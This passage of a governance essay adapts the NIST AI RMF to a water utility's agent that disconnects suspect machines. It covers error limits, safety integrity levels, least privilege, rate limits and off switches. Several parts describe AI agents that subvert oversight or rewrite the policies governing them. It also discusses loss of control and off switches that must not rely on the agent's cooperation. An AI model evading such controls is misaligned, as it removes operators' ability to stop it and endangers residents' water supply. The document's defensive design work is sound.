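Other parts of the framework need little change, and a few suit isolated deployments well. Under Measure 2.3, an organisation demonstrates the system's performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", which it can do without an outsider present. The utility has an advantage here over a company that sells to the public, because it knows exactly which machines are on its network and can build a copy. The vendor couldn't build that copy alone. NIST allows either qualitative or quantitative measures, so an engineer's impression that the agent "behaved well" might be enough. The profile should close this loophole by requiring a count wherever counting is possible.

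Measure 2.6 is the framework's main safety requirement, and it includes the condition that the system can fail safely, particularly when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. Many machines can fail safely by stopping, but stopping may not be safe for the utility's agent, because an intruder may remain on the network. If the agent instead disconnects every machine it suspects, the operators lose control of their pumps. The utility therefore has to decide what safe failure means for each type of machine. A suspect report server can go offline, but a suspect pump controller should probably stay connected while an alarm calls a person to the station. Recording these decisions may be one of the most useful parts of writing the profile, because the agent can't easily tell a report server from a pump controller.

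Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure. A utility's profile should state which of the two applies, because a larger budget would pay for a test network the utility had declined to buy but would not let it predict how the agent would respond to an unknown kind of attack. Under Measure 3.2, organisations should consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques. The 2025 profile by Barrett and colleagues is firmer, and makes tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure one of its minimum steps.

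### Three published adaptations

The utility can build on the work of three groups that have adapted the AI RMF, or begun to, for settings with serious consequences. Their adaptations differ considerably in purpose and completeness.

Barrett and colleagues began their 2022 guidance while NIST was still writing the framework. They thought the agency might lack the resources to write detailed advice on catastrophic risk, so they drafted small pieces it could insert. These cover unintended uses and misuse, factors that could lead to catastrophe, harm to human rights, and risk reporting. The most useful part for the utility is a scale for rating the size of an impact. It closely follows the scale in an older NIST guide to risk assessment but adds factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic for society.

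The 2022 guidance also warns about correlated failures, in which systems in several places go wrong together. This complicates the exchange among twenty utilities. Two accidents a year across twenty towns are manageable, and the other operators can learn from each one. But if all twenty utilities installed the same faulty update in the same week, all twenty towns would lose water at the same time, and no neighbour could lend tankers or engineers. This could happen without raising the average number of accidents.

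The Berkeley group later wrote full profiles. The 2025 version, by Barrett and colleagues, is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. Its minimum steps include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, testing models with red teams, and checking the results of all the high-priority steps before each go/no-go decision. The profile does not contain all the guidance a particular industry would need, but the utility could ask its vendor which of the minimum steps the developer of the underlying model had followed.

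A closer match is the profile for AI agents that Madkour, Newman and four colleagues published in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes it as a set of controls for systems that make independent decisions. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the profile with identifying real risks, such as agents that subvert oversight, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". As the title suggests, people can't rely on an off switch if the agent can rewrite the rules that govern it. The utility can test for this fairly easily. Its own profile should require that the agent has no permission to edit its instructions, its list of allowed actions or its logs, and an engineer should try each edit from the agent's account to confirm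 that it fails.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, published *National Security Addition to the NIST AI RMF Playbook* (Elluru, Howell and Garris, 2023), which adds text to NIST's suggestions for ten of the 18 outcomes in the map function. Most of the additions concern the harm that any AI system, including a commercial one, could do to national security, rather than how to run AI inside a classified agency. One example is fitness-tracking data that revealed the location of US military facilities. The paper has no entry for Map 5.1 or for any outcome in the measure function, so it is little help with missing incident reports or closed tests.

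Several of its suggestions are still worth borrowing. Elluru and colleagues ask who is accountable for national-security risks throughout the system's life, and how an adversary might exploit or disrupt it. They recommend testing people and AI together under conditions close to real use, including uses the designers didn't intend, and documenting every connection to an outside network. They also advise organisations to consult others who deploy similar technology, which supports the idea of an exchange among utilities. But much of the addition consists of questions, which an organisation could answer with nothing more than a confident paragraph, so the utility would have to turn each one into a test it could fail.

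NIST's critical-infrastructure profile should eventually fit the utility best. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists water, energy and transport among the sectors the profile will serve. In the concept note of April 2026, Sheh and Stanley promise guidance suited to old equipment and scattered sites. They also want operators to be able to state their requirements in a form that developers can act on, which the utility needs when it negotiates with its vendor.

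One of the needs Sheh and Stanley list, "deterministic behavior", will be hard to meet because it means that the same input always produces the same output. NIST, NSA and CISA describe AI agents as nondeterministic, and say this is one reason incidents involving them differ from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. The profile will have to exclude such agents from some functions or require simpler, predictable controls around them. The concept note's examples, which include tested guardrails for agents and deterministic fail-safe controllers for robots, suggest that NIST favours the simpler controls.

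The utility cannot comply with this profile yet, because the concept note contains no requirements or limits. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. No later draft seems to have appeared. NIST has been collecting comments through a mailing list and planned a discussion channel for what it calls a community of interest.

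*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares AI in infrastructure with the internet connections that utilities began to add in the 1990s, which have exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. It argues that operators should build in safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The utility would therefore do better to write its own profile now than to wait for NIST's, and to reconcile the two when NIST's arrives.

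### Four requirements for the utility's agent

The table below shows four outcomes (Map 5.1, Govern 5.1, Measure 2.3 and Measure 2.6) rewritten for the agent's disconnecting function. Only the Map and Govern outcomes assume some openness. All the numbers are invented.

| AI RMF outcome | Requirement | Evidence and owner | What the utility cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 5.1: estimate the likelihood and size of impacts | An engineer reviews every disconnection within a week and records it as correct, wrong or unclear, noting any near miss. Twice a year the utility swaps totals with other operators of the agent and revises its estimates. | Review log and dated estimates, from the control-network manager | Find public reports on similar agents, or check that other operators' totals are complete |
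| Govern 5.1: collect and use outside feedback | Staff compare each low-pressure complaint with the disconnection log within one working day. Shift operators, the hospital and the fire service can raise concerns and receive a written answer within 30 days. | Matched complaints and copies of answers, from the head of customer service | Show residents the logs, or learn about near misses from complaints |
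| Measure 2.3: test in conditions like the deployment setting | Before first use and before each update, the agent runs for 14 days on a copy of the network with every type of machine in service. Testers stage 200 suspicious events, 100 of them on healthy pump controllers. The agent must disconnect none of those 100. | Test plan fixed in advance and complete logs, from the head of engineering | Stage attacks that nobody has yet seen, or rule out rare errors |
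| Measure 2.6: show that the system is safe and fails safely | If the agent cannot identify a machine, it leaves it connected and alerts an operator within 60 seconds. If a station loses its controller, the pumps hold their last safe setting until a person takes over. | Timed drill at one station each quarter, from the head of operations | Drill every station at once, or compare residual risk with a limit it has not yet set |

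The first row includes an "unclear" category because an engineer often can't tell whether an intruder had taken over a machine. Suppose the year's 2,000 disconnections include 1,900 correct ones, two wrong ones and 98 that nobody can classify. If reviewers counted the unclear cases as correct, they would report an error rate of 0.1%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the utility should use that whole range in its estimate.

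The test on the copied network includes 100 healthy pump controllers because a random selection of events might include very few. Passing it is only modest evidence, because an agent that wrongly disconnected a healthy controller once in a thousand suspicious events would still pass about 90% of the time. The test is good at catching gross faults, such as an update that makes the agent treat every controller of one brand as compromised. It also delays each update by two weeks, so the utility needs a quicker route for patching security holes that attackers are already exploiting.

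The rule for unidentified machines also carries a risk, since a real intruder may stay connected for longer. The utility accepts that risk because it can send a person to the station, whereas the agent could cut off several stations before anyone arrived. If the utility had no staff on duty at night, the opposite rule might be safer for some machines.

### Whether profiles change decisions

All of this takes time. If each review in the first row takes 15 minutes, 2,000 reviews a year take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. One criticism is that profiles add this kind of work without changing decisions.

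Besides the AI RMF and the planned infrastructure profile, the utility could consult the profile for generative AI that NIST released in July 2024. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, uses the outcomes of a separate cybersecurity framework and covers both the protection of AI systems and the use of AI for defence, so it overlaps with the agent's job. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's summary, the profile does not replace any existing framework. Chip makers also have overlapping profiles. In December 2026, NIST issued a second draft of a cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturing (NIST, 2026). One of the main changes was to refine its relationship to an existing profile for manufacturing in general. NIST also removed a set of tables after feedback.

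There is little evidence that profiles improve decisions. The Berkeley group published a retrospective trial of its 2025 profile on existing models, but it can't show that a developer would have cancelled or delayed a release. The federal deadline of April 2026 is more informative, although it tested a binding memorandum rather than a profile. Where agencies retired or paused a use, the duty to stop non-compliant uses probably influenced the decision more than the form did.

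Outside pressure can give a profile some of that force. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for its examiners to use in evaluating how banks use AI. It includes risk tiers, illustrative controls and independent challenge, and banks have to expect examiners to ask about them. No examiner enforces a voluntary profile, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that insurers and courts may still expect organisations to make reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. That would give organisations a real incentive to use the guidance, but it could also encourage them to write for a future judge instead of their own engineers.

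The better reply is that a profile changes decisions if its authors attach a decision to each requirement. By that standard the table above is incomplete, because the utility could fail every row and carry on. It needs to add consequences such as these:

- If the agent disconnects a healthy pump controller during the test, the update does not go live.
- If a complaint leads to a disconnection that cut off a pump, the agent loses permission to disconnect that type of machine until engineers have found the cause.
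- If reviewers cannot classify more than 2% of disconnections, the utility improves its logging before it lets the agent do anything more.
- If the alert takes longer than 60 seconds in a drill, operators approve disconnections at that station until a repeat drill succeeds.

The 98 unclear cases in the earlier example come to 4.9%, so the third rule would already apply. An engineer who read only the reported error rate of 0.1% would have seen no reason to act.

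Tying each requirement to a decision also helps cut paperwork. If nobody can think of a result that would change what the utility does, the utility should probably drop the requirement, unless investigators would need the record after an accident. One piece of evidence can also serve several frameworks. The review log could support the monitoring outcomes of the AI RMF, the incident records that a cybersecurity profile calls for, and the totals that the utility exchanges with other operators.

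The part of the table on Measure 2.6 still has no consequence attached. The measure requires residual risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, and the utility can't fail that requirement until it decides how many wrong disconnections it will accept, and for which machines.

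## Setting the level of risk that will be accepted

The utility needs to define its risk tolerance specifically enough that a test could show the agent exceeds it. To do this, it should name a harm and state how often it will accept that harm. For example, it could specify that "the agent may cause a district-wide loss of pressure no more than once in 1,000 years," and engineers could work back from that limit to an acceptable error rate. No test result could contradict a statement like "We accept only minimal risk to the water supply," because it gives no specific harm or frequency.

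### Why the limit comes before the test

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses any risks. If the utility reversed the order, it might find that the agent had wrongly cut off a pump controller three times in 2,000 staged decisions. A manager who had promised to launch in March could then argue that the staged cases were unusually hard and that operators would have caught most of the errors. Both points might be true, but the manager would have been unlikely to raise them if the agent had made no errors. If the board had already set a limit of one error, the manager would have to ask openly for a higher limit. The utility also needs the limit to plan the test, because a lower error rate takes more trials to demonstrate.

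A limit can still change for good reasons. For example, if the hospital builds a larger tank, a loss of pressure does less harm. The utility should record the date and reason for the change and apply the new limit only to later tests.

### Who decides, and who bears the risk

NIST leaves the choice of risk level to the organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, places senior leaders in charge of overseeing how technology risk is governed. That keeps a project manager from setting the limit, but the utility's executives still have a conflict of interest, because they save the cost of a night-shift analyst while the residents lose their water if the agent fails.

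Airlines and aircraft makers don't have this choice because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Its limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. According to course material from The Open University, scientists measure a risk, but society as a whole decides whether to tolerate it. At the utility, engineers could propose a limit and the board could adopt it, subject to approval by a regulator or an elected council.

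Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets stricter limits for people who have a risk imposed on them. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a worker's risk of death as unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in 1 million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.

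Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the organisation has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. The organisation must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a measure that prevented one death a century would be worth £10,000 a year. An employer would probably still have to buy it at £15,000 a year, because the duty is weighted towards safety.

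The limits apply to individuals because averages can hide a much greater risk to one person. For example, one of the district's 20,000 residents might have dialysis at home and a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a district-wide pressure loss. If such a loss occurs once in 1,000 years, this resident's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That is in the tolerable range, so the utility should look for reasonable precautions, such as a tank at the house. Averaged over the whole district, the same risk is 1 in 2 billion a year, which would seem too low to justify a tank.

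These figures are less scientific than they look. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the actual risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, which makes it lenient for most other work. HSE itself says the limits "rarely bite". For example, a British construction worker's risk was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. For major industrial sites, HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk from a group of plants at Canvey Island, which ministers had judged just tolerable, and warned that the limit might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. In 2025, HSE said it did not intend to change its framework's principles.

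### Safety integrity levels

HSE's limits cover risks to people, but engineers also need limits for equipment. Many get them from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic protection systems, such as one that shuts a valve before a tank overflows. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
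|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

*Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a page by the equipment maker Omron, explains how to choose a safety integrity level (SIL) for protective equipment that is rarely needed. The engineer divides the tolerable frequency of the accident by how often the protection will be needed. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the owner tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, the protection may fail at most 1 in every 100 times it is needed, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

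An AI system does not fit this scheme easily. The failure rates in the table describe random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. A software design fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, so the standard relies mainly on careful design and checking to prevent it. An AI agent's mistakes are more like design faults. If the agent misreads one brand of pump controller, its error rate depends on how many of those controllers the utility owns, and a single purchase could double it. Any error limit for the agent therefore holds only for a stated mix of machines and events.

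International standards do not yet settle how to apply functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers, to AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance (including on how security threats affect safety), and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024 and closed comments on a committee draft of the examples in April 2026. The utility therefore has no finished set of requirements to adopt, but it can put conventional safeguards around the agent, which is one of the arrangements the 2024 report covers.

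### An error limit for the utility's agent

The utility has two such safeguards. Operators watch the pumps and can reconnect a controller that the agent has wrongly cut off. If they don't notice, a mechanical backup, a valve that opens by itself when pressure falls, lets in water from a hilltop tank. A dangerous error is a wrong disconnection that would cost a whole district its pressure if both safeguards failed. The highest acceptable rate of such errors is:

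maximum dangerous-error rate = F ÷ (n × m × b)

Here F is the tolerated number of district-wide losses a year, n is the number of decisions a year, m is the share of dangerous errors that operators miss, and b is the share of those missed errors in which the backup also fails.

The utility tolerates one loss in 1,000 years, so F is 0.001. If operators miss 1 dangerous error in 10 and the backup fails 1 time in 100, both safeguards fail on 1 dangerous error in 1,000. The utility can therefore accept one dangerous error a year. The agent makes 2,000 decisions a year, so its limit is one dangerous error in 2,000 decisions.

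Without the safeguards, the limit would be one in two million. Most of the safety comes from the operators and the valve, so the agent can be fairly unreliable by engineering standards. One dangerous error a year is about 1 in 9,000 per hour, more than ten times the highest rate allowed even for SIL 1.

The calculation covers only wrong disconnections. An agent that never disconnected anything would meet that limit while leaving every intruder on the network, so the utility needs a second limit for missed intrusions. It should set a third limit for runs of errors, which a yearly average does not show.

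### Why safeguards must fail independently

If the operators instead rely on the agent's own display, they see its mistakes presented as facts. When the agent wrongly decides that a pump controller has been taken over, for example, the display marks the controller as compromised and the disconnection as a success. The operators then miss half of the dangerous errors instead of a tenth, and both safeguards fail for 1 error in 200. The utility can therefore accept only one dangerous error every five years. This lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000 decisions, which is five times stricter than before, even though the agent itself has not changed.

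The two safeguards can also share a weakness with each other. Multiplying 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 is correct only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the operators have missed the error. On a night when a crew has closed the backup valve for maintenance, for example, the operators expect odd pressure readings from that station, so they ignore a real fall. If every failure of the backup happened on such a night, both safeguards would fail for 1 error in 100, even though each had the same average failure rate as before. The limit would then be 1 in 20,000, ten times stricter than the original.

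Engineers call these common-cause failures. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group, covers them and the effect of imperfect testing in its training on how to calculate failure rates. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a third edition is expected in early 2027. IEC lists requirements on common-cause failures among the planned changes to Part 2.

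Most current models of AI risk also assume that their uncertain quantities are uncorrelated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says this assumption is rarely justified and points out that a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be correlated.

The utility can remove the obvious connections, though it can't prove independence. It could give operators a pressure gauge wired separately from the agent's network, and forbid the agent to disconnect anything at a station while that station's backup valve is closed. It should then measure how often operators notice a fault when the agent's display is wrong, and use that figure in the formula.

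### What frontier developers have left undefined

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 and found that none had a risk tolerance as complete as the utility's.

The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored lower.

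The main omission from the frameworks is the probability of harm that a company will accept. xAI specifies a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company says what probability of such an event would make it stop. Their definitions are as consistent with an annual chance of one in a hundred as with one in a million. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on it.

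The study has several limitations. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with a strict internal limit could score badly. They also checked whether commitments existed but did not assess their quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored. The gap between 16% and 13% probably means little because the scoring depends on judgement. The absence of probabilities is stronger evidence because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

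xAI shows why a written limit matters. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them. Outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had contained numbers.

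Most developers use capability thresholds in place of a risk limit. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. But if each new model may add 10% to the existing risk, ten models can raise the total to 2.6 times its original level even if every developer follows the rule. A marginal rule needs a fixed baseline or an overall cap to prevent this.

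### Whether AI risk can be quantified

Developers have a serious defence in that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that the methods used for reactors and spacecraft assume engineers can identify most failures in advance. A general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its opaque workings can hide the error. For some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant accident record. *Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes an earlier complaint that machine-learning research has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that insurers' methods work well for financial losses but can miss harm from interacting risks.

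A precise number can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In the utility's calculation, each safeguard's failure rate could easily be three times higher or lower than estimated, so the limit of 5 in 10,000 could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 45 in 10,000.

Supporters of quantification mostly accept this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that numbers are "only as valid as their assumptions" and does not claim that they are more accurate than descriptions. The advantage of numbers is that other people can challenge those assumptions. An experienced operator can dispute the claim that the shift misses one error in ten, but will find little to dispute in a statement that the risk is "moderate".

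Rough ranges can also be enough to make a decision. In the utility's review log, 2 of the year's 2,000 disconnections were wrong and 98 were unclear. If one wrong disconnection in twenty is dangerous, the agent's dangerous-error rate is between 0.5 and 25 per 10,000 disconnections. The limit of 5 per 10,000 lies inside that range, so the utility cannot say that the agent meets it. The utility should investigate the unclear cases before debating small differences in the estimate.

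When the evidence is too weak even for such a range, an organisation can use broad bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a ten-level scale that combines the severity of a harm with likelihood bands spanning orders of magnitude. An organisation can also add a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that covers later improvements in a model, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people get around. According to the Singapore Consensus, better measurement should reduce the need for large margins. This gives developers a commercial reason to pay for better measurement.

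Other limits need no probability. HSE's three regions also apply to risks that nobody can quantify, according to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. Safety engineers also set goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The utility could require that no single error by the agent cut off more than one pumping station, and an engineer could check this from the network's design. But that rule would allow the agent to cut off one station every week, so the utility needs the numerical limit as well.

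The argument against using numbers is therefore strongest for catastrophic harm from general-purpose models, and much weaker for a system that does one job and has 2,000 recorded decisions a year. Even for frontier models, the argument applies only to precise estimates. A developer could still state a broad range of probability that it would refuse to accept.

### Uses ruled out whatever the estimate

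Some uses are forbidden no matter how low their estimated risk is. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. Jackson and colleagues compare such bans to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines.

There are two reasons to ban a use of AI. The first is that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", as HSE accepts. This reason is stronger when the likelihood is poorly estimated, because an estimate of a tiny probability could be wrong by a large factor. The second is that the use is wrong in itself. A lower error rate would not make a social scoring system acceptable, so measuring that rate would not help decide whether to ban the system.

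California's SB 53 sets a legal threshold for catastrophic risk but doesn't forbid large developers to build models that pose such a risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it requires these developers to assess that risk and publish their safeguards.

Banning a use gives up its benefits even where the danger is small, and people will argue about which cases the ban covers. If the utility forbids its agent to disconnect the pump controller that supplies the hospital, an intruder on that machine can stay until a person responds. The utility might reasonably accept that risk if an engineer is always on duty at the station. It would also have to remove the agent's permission to send the disconnect command, because a rule in a policy document would not stop the agent from sending it.

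## Limiting what the system is allowed to do

If the utility's agent has no way to disconnect the hospital's pump controller, it cannot do so by mistake, however often it errs. For this reason, reducing a system's authority is often a surer safeguard than improving the model. A better model makes fewer errors, but the utility can only estimate how many fewer, and one bad update could reverse the gain. A limit on authority puts a ceiling on the damage:

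greatest damage = k × H

In this formula, which does not include the error rate, k is the largest number of harmful actions the agent can take before something stops it, and H is the worst harm one action can do.

Suppose the utility has 12 pumping stations, each serving one district, and a faulty update makes the agent treat every pump controller as compromised. Without a limit, the agent could cut off all 12 stations within a minute. If the network equipment blocks further actions after the agent disconnects one controller, and only an engineer can lift the block, the other 11 districts keep their normal supply. Without that limit, a model with a tenth of the usual error rate might still cut off all 12 stations, because the 12 errors have the same cause.

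Limits on an agent cap the harm it can do only if it cannot get around the equipment that enforces them. The cap also covers only the harm that the agent does by acting. Limits can leave the agent unable to prevent other harm, such as damage by an intruder it has no power to stop.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, build a whole scheme on such limits in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Their subject is loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They recommend that organisations work on three things outside the model:

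- The deployment context is the system's intended use together with the environment it runs in.
- Affordances are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account or a network connection.
- Permissions determine what the system may do with those resources.

A system can post on a social media site only if it can reach the site and has permission to post there.

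Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and complexity or lack of time makes it likely to spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. Software that only transcribes old documents for an army would not qualify. Malfunctions do more harm in high-stakes contexts, though they are not necessarily more common there.

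Sorting systems by capability is difficult because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. The scheme avoids this problem because an organisation can decide which machines a system may reach without answering these questions. The same limits help whether the system pursues a goal nobody intended or malfunctions.

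Stix and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical assistant that manages someone's email. They would remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to answer messages. It doesn't need permission to delete messages either, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well and the user can get them back. If the assistant can read the user's files, it could attach a confidential document to a reply, so the user could confine it to one folder or approve each message before it goes out. The calendar could show the assistant which hours are free without showing the names of the appointments.

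The playbook argues for these limits but does not measure how much risk they remove. It mainly covers disasters on a national scale or worse, and a water outage in one district would probably count as a "deviation". The method still suits the utility because it does not depend on the size of the disaster.

### Whether to deploy at all

Some uses should be prohibited outright. Stix and colleagues would reject giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards, because the consequences of losing control would be absolute. (Rules on autonomous weapons are a separate matter.) For other uses, their checklist leaves the organisation to judge whether the remaining risks outweigh the benefits.

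CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers more practical help for computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the utility's pump controllers. CISA wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. It advises operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before choosing AI. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information.

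The utility should therefore compare its agent with a version that only raises alarms, and with a human analyst. If the agent runs on a language model, CISA's warning arguably applies to disconnecting pump controllers, which can leave a district without water. The warning applies less strongly to disconnecting machines that only store reports.

### What the system can reach

According to CISA, predictive models typically run close to industrial equipment, while language models are typically used in business offices, possibly with data exported from the control network. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a lasting connection back in. An attacker who took over the AI system would then have no route to the equipment.

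The utility cannot follow this advice completely, because the agent cannot disconnect a machine without sending a command. It can come close by running the agent on a separate machine in the same building, which would receive a copy of the network traffic over a one-way link. The agent could send requests back only through a small conventional program, which would accept only requests to disconnect a named machine and check the name against a list that engineers maintain. With this list, the agent no longer has to distinguish a report server from a pump controller.

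The agent also needs its own account. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and their own permissions. Each AI agent should have only the permissions its role requires, a rule known as least privilege. For agents that defend networks, as the utility's does, the profile also recommends taking the same precautions as with privileged human users and reviewing the agents' privileges periodically. If the agent shared the engineers' account, nobody could tell from the logs whether the agent or an engineer had disconnected a machine, and locking the agent out in an emergency would also lock out the engineers.

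According to Inside Privacy, the draft has no legal force because the framework behind it is voluntary. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026.

### What it may do alone

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI), describes four parts: limiting agents' powers in advance; making people accountable for agents; applying technical controls throughout an agent's life, such as restricting it to approved services; and informing and training users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes limits on tools, permissions, environments and actions as the primary defence against harmful actions.

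The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step. It accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. For the utility, a sensible checkpoint comes before any action that could take a pumping station out of the operators' control.

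CISA similarly advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. By that standard, the agent now has too much authority, because it can cut off a pump controller without human approval. But "limit" allows exceptions, and organisations could follow all three documents and still give their agents quite different amounts of authority. Megas and colleagues also recommend that an organisation name a person responsible for what the agent does.

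### Rate, size and reversibility

Permission to act alone should also have limits. Suppose the agent may disconnect report servers, which account for 1,900 of its 2,000 disconnections a year, but the conventional program stops it after three in any clock hour until an operator resets it. If the disconnections fell at random through the year, the agent would need more than three in the same hour less than once a year, so the limit would cause little trouble on ordinary days. But a real attack may hit many machines at once, and the limit would then block necessary disconnections, so an operator must be able to lift it quickly.

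Limits on size matter more for pump settings, where small errors can add up. If the agent could change a pump's speed, the furthest it could drift before someone noticed would be:

greatest unnoticed change = s × (T ÷ t)

In this formula, s is the largest change allowed in one step, t is the shortest time between steps, and T is the time between checks. With steps of two percentage points every ten minutes and a check every half hour, the pump's speed could change by six points between checks. Checking once per eight-hour shift would allow a change of 96 points, which is almost no limit, so the speed also needs a fixed minimum and maximum.

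An agent should have more freedom to take actions that can be reversed. If it disconnects a report server, an operator can reconnect the server from the control room in a minute. But if it closes a large valve too fast, the pressure surge can burst a pipe, and reopening the valve won't repair it. The agent should be given the mildest action that does the job, just as an email assistant should archive messages instead of deleting them.

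### Failure and switching off

The utility must also decide what happens when the agent stops. CISA calls for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds at which operators stop using the AI system's output. Staff need a written procedure for bypassing or replacing the system. Manual control works only if someone can still do the job by hand, and CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can erode these skills. The utility could maintain them by running one shift a month without the agent.

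Megas and colleagues advise organisations that use AI for cyber defence to define the conditions for disabling its autonomy while they respond to a risk. The utility might withdraw the agent's power to act alone if any of these occurs:

- It requests the disconnection of controllers at two stations within an hour.
- Its log stops or disagrees with the network equipment's log.
- An operator reverses two of its disconnections in one day.
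- Its software or instructions change without an approved update.

The agent could keep raising alarms in this state. A conventional program should check the conditions, and the operator's off switch should cancel the agent's account at the network equipment, so that neither the check nor the switch depends on the agent's cooperation.

### When human approval works

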